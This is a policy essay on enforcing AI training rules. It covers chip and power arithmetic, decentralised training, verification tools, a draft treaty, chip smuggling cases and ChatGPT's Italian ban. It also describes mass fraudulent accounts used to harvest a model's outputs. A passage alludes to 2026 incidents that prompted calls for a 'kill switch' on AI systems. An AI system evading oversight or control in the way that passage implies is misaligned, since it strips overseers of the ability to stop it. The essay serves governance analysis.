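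The trial's main limitation now is that it tested models from mid-2025. If the lag is four months on general tests, anyone could probably download comparable models by the end of that year, and the trial suggests that those downloads did not give many beginners the skills of a virologist. Its results don't cover the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the developer's own assessment and concerns skilled teams, so it doesn't contradict the trial. It suggests that a state programme, which already has laboratories and trained staff, may gain from AI before a lone beginner does.

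### Matching the rule to the actor

For frontier companies, the 2026 incidents support compulsory containment, monitoring, incident reporting and outside inspection, starting during training and testing. A training licence is a defensible way to impose these duties, because officials could withdraw it from a company that kept failing to meet them. The incidents also undermine the claim that rules on law-abiding developers restrain only harmless ones. An emergency power to stop a system would suit this danger too, and AP reports that some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch". However, this would not have helped OpenAI before 19 July, because the company did not yet know that it had a system to stop.

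The espionage campaign is a reason to control hostile states' access to the best models by checking customers, watching accounts and protecting models from theft. A licence would help if it required these measures, but a targeted law could require them too. Neither would constrain a state that trains its own model or downloads one.

The evasion argument is largely right about criminals who use open-weight models. These models lag the most capable closed ones by only a few months, which favours building resilience over trying to keep models from criminals. In the biology trial, almost all of the novices failed with or without AI, which supports controls on materials, such as DNA screening, over a general licence aimed at beginners with 2025 models. The trial does not show what a skilled group could do with a 2026 model, and the case for keeping the most capable models closed is considerably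 stronger for such groups.

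## Whether large-scale AI training can be hidden

Criminals who download a model don't need to train one, but firms and states that train their own need many chips. Officials can enforce a pause or a training licence on these firms and states only if they can find the chips.

Enforcement proposals concentrate on compute because data and know-how are easy to copy. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists four properties of compute that help governments, taken from earlier work by Sastry and colleagues. Large collections of chips are detectable. Sellers can exclude a customer by refusing to supply it. Officials can count chips. And the supply chain runs through a handful of companies: according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. (The BlockTrain paper itself proposes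 a way round this control, in which many owners of ordinary hardware train a model together.)

### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips N follows from the size of the run:

N = C / (P × u × t)

C is the training compute, P is the peak speed of one chip, u is the fraction of that speed achieved during training (utilization), and t is the length of the run in seconds.

For an H100, P is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A specification table from the University of Tübingen lists 1,979 trillion for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but that figure relies on a shortcut that ordinary training does not use. Without the shortcut, the figure is half as large. A utilization of 40% is between the 30% assumed in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) and the 50% that Scher and colleagues assume. At 40%, one H100 would perform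 about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

An H100 chip alone draws up to 700 watts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. A small allowance for cooling raises that to 1.4 kilowatts. The costs below assume a price of about $31,000 per chip, as implied by MIRI's draft.

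| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> (EU presumption of systemic risk) | 2,900 | $90 million | 4 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (California's threshold) | 29,000 | $900 million | 40 MW |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145,000 | $4.5 billion | 200 MW |

At 30% utilization, every figure would be a third higher, and at 50%, a fifth lower. The formula seems about right when checked against a real training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 16,384 H100s. The formula gives 67 days for that run, and Meta's log of hardware failures covers 54 days of the training.

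The power figures are too high for a developer with the latest chips, because performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 40 MW now would need about 16 MW in two years.

A developer can also use fewer chips and wait longer. About 800 H100s could do the 10<sup>25</sup> run in a year. But very long runs rarely pay, since a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. Rahman, who works at MIRI, takes a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

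T = 1 / (g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>)

The three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that T would be about two years under MIRI's draft treaty, which would slow growth in all three. A pause that works would therefore give a hidden project more time to train with fewer chips, but also more time in which an employee might reveal it.

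### What an inspector would see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW. There are probably more now.

A 4 MW site would not be on that list, and it would be far below the 20 MW threshold in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data-centre bill. Its power use wouldn't distinguish it from many other commercial buildings, so an inspector would need sales records, a tip or a look inside to identify it.

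The list would include a 40 MW site, as well as the building housing the imagined company's 20,000 chips, which would draw about 28 MW. A regulator could reasonably hope to visit every listed building in its own country and know who owns it.

A 200 MW site is hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 240 MW for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and 350 MW for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, both due for expansion. For comparison, two of the aluminium smelters that use the most power in the world use 1.2 and 1.6 GW. Rahman says nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because satellites can detect the buildings and grid operators can detect the power use.

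A determined state might still be able to hide large-scale training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state may be able to generate the power covertly. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably do not exist today but could appear once governments take superintelligence seriously.

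Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Under the pause Hendrycks wants, companies could keep selling their existing models, so the same data centres would keep running. Inspectors would have to tell permitted work for customers from forbidden training, and satellite images would be little help. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

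### How the threshold loses its grip

The compute needed to train a model to a given capability is falling by an estimated 3-fold to 60-fold a year, as discussed earlier, so inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites. If a capability now needs 2,900 H100s for 100 days, then at 3-fold a year, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could produce it in the same time after a little under five years. At 10-fold a year, they could do so after a little over two.

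Scher and colleagues accept this arithmetic and say that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They worry more about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about 7-fold, which amounts to roughly two years of progress at once. With a steady decline, inspectors could at least see that their threshold was going out of date.

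A second weakness is that models now gain much of their ability after the initial training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts at a problem and developers adjust it towards the ones that score well. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which computers in different places can do with little coordination. Epoch AI describes the INTELLECT-2 project, in which more than 800 groups of machines produced attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. Producing the attempts used about four times as much compute as adjusting the model.

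A law can cover this stage if it is written to include it. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, and MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of a finished model.

Compute used to run a model is a harder problem, because limits on training don't count it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that many small deployments in different places may together match one large deployment while each is too small to notice. Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will also need "more invasive measures" to control its use.

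However, this undermines the training threshold more than control of chips. Running thousands of copies of a large model still takes a lot of hardware, and a chip register would count that hardware no matter what it was used for. *Beyond Training* also falls back on hardware controls.

### Training over the internet

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step, over connections thousands of times faster than home internet, so developers put them in one building. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately for many steps before averaging their results. Epoch AI cites experiments with up to 500 steps between exchanges and only a small loss of performance.

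*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading training across sites. In the first, a big company links several of its own data centres. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 10 GW run across about a dozen sites, or around 800 MW each. Inspectors would have more places to visit but no trouble finding them. In the second, many owners of small amounts of hardware pool it over the internet, and nobody would spot those sites from space.

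The largest published run of the second kind, as of May 2026, was Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) by participants who could join and leave freely. The model roughly matched Meta's Llama-2-70B, scoring 67.1% against Llama's 65.6% on a broad test of knowledge and 80.6% against 84.3% on a test of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the result was nearly three years behind what a large company could do in one place, though Meta had used almost twice as much text.

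Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations by Rahman's figures, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold, a two-hundredth of California's and a thousandth of the largest run in the table above. The organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-centre hardware rather than the kind hobbyists have in gaming computers. The project also operated in the open and used a public blockchain for coordination. The run is good evidence that training over the internet works at this size, but weak evidence on whether anyone could do it in secret.

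Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. The largest decentralised run had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs, and the largest active network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would match frontier runs in about five and a half years.

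Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could technically reach frontier scale but is unlikely to do so this decade, because somebody would have to supply the chips. It looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. These comparisons suggest that today's decentralized training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, a range too wide to settle much. Adding participants also wastes compute. Going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much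 compute as a single site.

A well-funded developer would not need volunteers. Rahman simulated one that spreads out its own hardware, and found that it could exceed both the EU and the California thresholds, but at a higher cost than usual, which would reach billions of dollars for California's. Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 groups of chips, and some of its results assume up to 250 times as many. The simulated model that reached California's threshold was only about as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth of the size, so exceeding a threshold is easier than matching a competitor.

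So this is a serious problem for a rule with a low threshold. It is a minor one for a rule about frontier training, but that may change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile" and suggests that such training could become harder to detect within a decade.

### Which checks exist

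Governments have implemented very little of this verification. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The table shows the position at the end of 2026.

| Check | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers above a threshold | Training by companies that obey the law | In force in the EU and California; the federal reporting duty has lapsed |
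| Reports by cloud providers | Customers who rent large amounts of compute | Proposed |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites, but not what they compute | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden work at a site of any size | Protected under California's law; an international channel is only a design |
| Register of chips | Chips that have gone missing | Proposed |
| Inspections under an AI treaty | What the chips are doing | Design only, modelled on nuclear and chemical treaties |
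| Chips that prove remotely what they are doing | Forbidden training | Early research |

Dispersed training most weakens the checks that already work best. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that splitting training among small clusters makes inspections for undeclared sites less useful. Whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work. Suppliers' documents could also expose a hidden data centre, because data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* rates human sources (whistleblowers, leaks, spies and interviews) as highly feasible and says they could be ready within a year.

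Rahman also ranks chip tracking, whistleblowers, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary detective work among the most effective countermeasures. Training across dispersed sites is less efficient than training at one, so an evader needs more unregistered chips.

How complete a chip register must be depends on the size of the training run it is meant to detect. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. A hidden run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need nearly 1% of them, and even a register kept fairly carelessly should be enough to detect that. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need about one chip in 5,400. Smuggled chips would already be missing from the register, so a register complete enough to detect the smaller run looks out of reach for now.

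MIRI's draft treaty combines most of these checks:

1. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries locate existing chips from sales records, compulsory reports, power data and tips.
2. Owners move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility.
3. A new technical body monitors the chip factories and has to approve sales and transfers.
4. Anyone planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations submits the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and the technical body can pause the run.
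5. A country that suspects cheating can request an inspection at short notice, and employees can report violations confidentially.

The fifth step seems to have a weakness: either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. According to MIRI's summary, the two countries would initially make up the council that approves these inspections, and it would act only by unanimous consent. To compensate, the draft has both countries keep monitoring each other with their own intelligence services. Refusing an inspection would also be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove a violation, and the other country would have to decide how to respond.

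### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

Constantin reports that Hodak told Hendrycks it would. Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful version of the argument in their 2023 essay on licensing, now hosted by the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They predicted that cheaper training would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". Other opponents of a pause fear that a world authority strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny, which they consider about as catastrophic as the outcomes the pause is meant to prevent.

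The usual reply is that visiting a few hundred industrial buildings is not surveillance of everyone, which is right for a rule about the largest runs. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about $900 million of chips and a site that would be on a list of roughly 500. Inspectors would intrude on the companies that own those sites, and might learn their trade secrets, but would have no reason to look at anybody's laptop or read anybody's messages. Hendrycks proposed halting only the biggest runs, so Hodak's description does not fit the proposal he was answering. Reading the public's internet traffic would come much closer to what Hodak fears, but Rahman expects it to be ineffective against hidden training.

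The objection gets stronger as the threshold falls. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations the site may draw only 4 MW, so officials would need a chip register as well as a list of buildings. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would reach much further. MIRI says that this is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, and that the limit would not cover most household and personal use. Governments would also interview researchers to check that they were obeying the draft's research limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That is far short of surveillance of everyone, but it might not reassure scientists who have to account to the state for their research.

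The objection also grows stronger as training requires less compute. Suppose a government wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach for twenty years. If it keeps the threshold fixed, it can continue to inspect only large sites, but eventually someone will reach the capability below the threshold. If it lowers the threshold every year, it moves towards monitoring home computers. It can instead try to stop the research that reduces the compute needed for training. MIRI favours restricting research largely to avoid monitoring everybody's hardware. If the restrictions failed, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the surveillance.

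Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict what nuclear scientists may publish. This defence is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is fairly likely and fairly near. Anyone who doubts this would be accepting decades of controls on research for very little benefit, and would do better to support a rule that covers only the largest sites and expires after a few years.

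## How far restrictions on AI chips and services have been evaded

US export controls on AI chips are the closest real test of the evasion argument. No government has yet searched for a hidden frontier training run, so arguments about finding one rest largely on calculation. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rule a year later, and in April 2025 extended it to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

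### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the total, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

To estimate smuggling from the supply side, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which covered the alleged diversion of about 157,000 chips. Many of these chips are newer and faster than the H100, so the total is nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered the figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

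A simplified version shows how much depends on the last step. Two cases, described below, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. Take the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for them (three-quarters of the chips in the larger case, half in the other), add all the smaller cases, and deduct a fifth for inaccurate reporting. That leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents of detected smuggling. The total is this number divided by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

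| Share detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this end, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its median detection rate is about 25%, and its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which is reasonable but provides only weak evidence.

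Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month. Sales per dealer are far less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI also allowed for buyers who avoid dealers, and for much larger dealers while the H20 ban was in force. One of them reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 chips and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

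The figure of 660,000 is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the supply-side one. Their agreement is only moderately reassuring, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

Other researchers have reached lower but compatible figures. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converts all three to H100-equivalents:

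| Median estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, added to the CNAS figure | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(Medians of separate years don't add up exactly.) Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the smuggled chips were the newest ones. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

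Smuggling has been even harder to forecast. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They later thought the actual number was more than ten times that.

### Dummy servers and missing chips

The largest case became public in March 2026. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker worked as follows:

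1. They had a company in Southeast Asia order servers, supposedly for its own use.
2. The manufacturer shipped the servers through Taiwan to that company.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. When inspectors wanted to see the servers, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas.

The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach California's compute threshold in about 100 days. According to the indictment, security cameras filmed the broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas before a visit by Commerce officials.

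These are allegations, though the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro, is not a defendant. Its co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

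The evidence in the other large case is weaker. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list the next month. Commerce did not add the company to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence, until 23 November 2026. A listing blocks future purchases but does not recover missing chips. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the department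 had added no one to the list since October 2025.

Public records reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months, as part of larger contracts. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low. The shipments' value is a small fraction of the $2.5 billion case, so such records may capture little of a large scheme.

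Enforcement was also thin. According to Grunewald and Fist, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for these rules, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget. The smuggling figures therefore reflect evasion under weak enforcement, and better enforcement might reduce that evasion considerably.

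### Getting the computing power legally

Chinese companies could also buy some AI chips legally. Before April 2025, they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limit. Epoch AI converts this to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of its median estimate for smuggling.

The US government has also granted exceptions to its rule. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has about the same computing power as an H100 but more memory, to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25%, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled to China through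 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, which Epoch AI's estimates leave out. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

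A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in just over a year.

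Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

A customer could still try to rent just under 750 H100s from each of several providers. The rule counts data centres networked to work as a unit together, but an operator may not know what its customer rents elsewhere. The department's authority over remote access is also open to question. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to grant it that authority, apparently because BIS thought it needed the legislation.

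### A large leak and a large gap

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Those shares would put China's total at roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power. Using Epoch AI's separate count of 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, China's share would be closer to 13%. Both critics and defenders of licensing can cite these numbers.

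The median estimate implies that smuggling increased China's computing power by more than half, since the country had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. The smuggled chips would be enough for four simultaneous runs of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations if someone could bring them together. Many are probably scattered among buyers of a few hundred each, but the Supermicro scheme alone may have involved enough chips for one such run. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

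A defender will answer that China was still far behind. The Institute for Progress's earlier figures, on which a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, allow a rough estimate of what smuggling gained:

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of China's computing power | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Increase over legal and domestic supply | 24% | 55% | 133% |
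| Value in months of AI progress | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The estimates of time gained are based on the assumption that smuggled chips reached China's leading AI companies in the same proportion as other chips. If those companies got a larger share of the smuggled chips, smuggling gained them more time than estimated. But even the high estimate is well short of 13 months.

It's much harder to say how far the controls themselves held China back, because nobody knows how much computing power it would have had without them. If it would have held 18% of the world's total, the controls have halved its share to 9%. But China might have held only 9% anyway, perhaps because its companies had less money to spend, in which case the controls haven't reduced its share. The controls also gave China a reason to support its own chipmakers, and after Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, the Chinese government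 restricted H20 imports itself.

If the controls made chips scarce in China, smuggled chips should cost far more than legal ones. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips did not cost much more than chips in the United States and arrived within weeks. This is evidence that the controls were ineffective, at least for buyers of modest quantities. Epoch AI, however, says resale prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. Only two of the 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 used Chinese chips, so Chinese developers clearly wanted American ones.

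How much this evidence bears on a pause or a training licence depends on who would enforce the rule. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only have to avoid the police until the chips cross the border. An American company that trained without a licence would break the law where its staff live. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the Chinese government would help look for the chips. The smuggling record is therefore a fair guide to how much people would evade a rule that one country imposes on another, but it probably overstates how much they would evade a domestic licence or a treaty.

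### Checking where a chip is

Most proposed fixes try to raise the detection rate, and one way to do that is to have chips verify roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a reply that fast means the chip cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Relabelling the hardware would not fool this test, provided nobody can extract the key.

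A chip that is unplugged or offline will not respond to the test, so officials have to treat a missing response as a reason to investigate. The test also does not identify who is renting the chip.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks possible on a large scale. The original version, from May 2025, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The March 2026 version allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections should be random, because smugglers can prepare for a visit they expect. The alleged replicas in the warehouse support this point, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

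Manufacturers' doubts about the feasibility of tracking chips have weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not confirm this, but on 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software, which can show US auditors where the chips are.

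Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act by 4 December 2026, though some headlines suggest otherwise. The March vote was by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, not the full House. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* concerns a different measure, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information produces. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version. Both chambers still had to pass that bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment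 looked likely.

### When Italy lost ChatGPT

Getting round a restriction on an online service takes much less effort than smuggling a server. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Access returned on 28 April. Because the change was sudden and affected only one country, economists could treat it as a natural experiment.

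Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Internet searches for ways around the block and use of Tor, a network that disguises a user's location, both rose significantly in Italy compared with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed similar trends before the ban.

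The 50% figure is doubtful, because ChatGPT was only four months old and it is unlikely that half of Italian programming depended on it. Some programmers may have spent those two days trying to regain access. A later study by the same researchers, with more than 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The recovery also doesn't prove that everyone evaded the ban, since some people could have returned to ordinary search engines.

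The evidence that users evaded the restriction is stronger than the evidence about its effect on output. OpenAI itself, however, obeyed almost at once and negotiated its return. A regulator can therefore expect a large company to comply even when many of its customers do not, and a licence to train depends on the company's compliance.

### Copying a model through its answers

Some customers use a model's answers to train a competing model, a form of distillation that American companies prohibit in their terms of service. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

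DeepSeek has denied that its R1 model learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though it accepts that the web text used in training may include their output. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute without the accusers' account records and the training data of the accused. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome and has long argued for tighter chip controls.

It is also uncertain how much such copying helps. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 3% of the text used to train Covenant-72B. That would teach a model little general knowledge, but carefully chosen examples of coding or reasoning can help a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text.

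Sellers can check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, but Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce. Sellers therefore have to look for patterns across thousands of accounts, and they have no reliable way to know how many campaigns they have missed.

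## What bans on weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals show

US chip controls are four years old, and China never agreed to them. An international AI agreement would have more in common with treaties, several of which have restricted dangerous technologies for decades. The four discussed here cover nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For each, the questions are what the treaty restricts, who evaded it, how long others took to find out, what the evaders achieved, and why most countries complied.

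### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids every other member to acquire nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so their weapons don't violate the treaty.

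Iraq did join, but ran a secret programme to enrich uranium through the 1980s. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, but they saw only the buildings Iraq had declared, while forbidden work went on elsewhere on the same site. They learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them in everywhere. By then Iraq had kept the programme secret for about ten years but had not built a bomb. The IAEA then drew up an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites.

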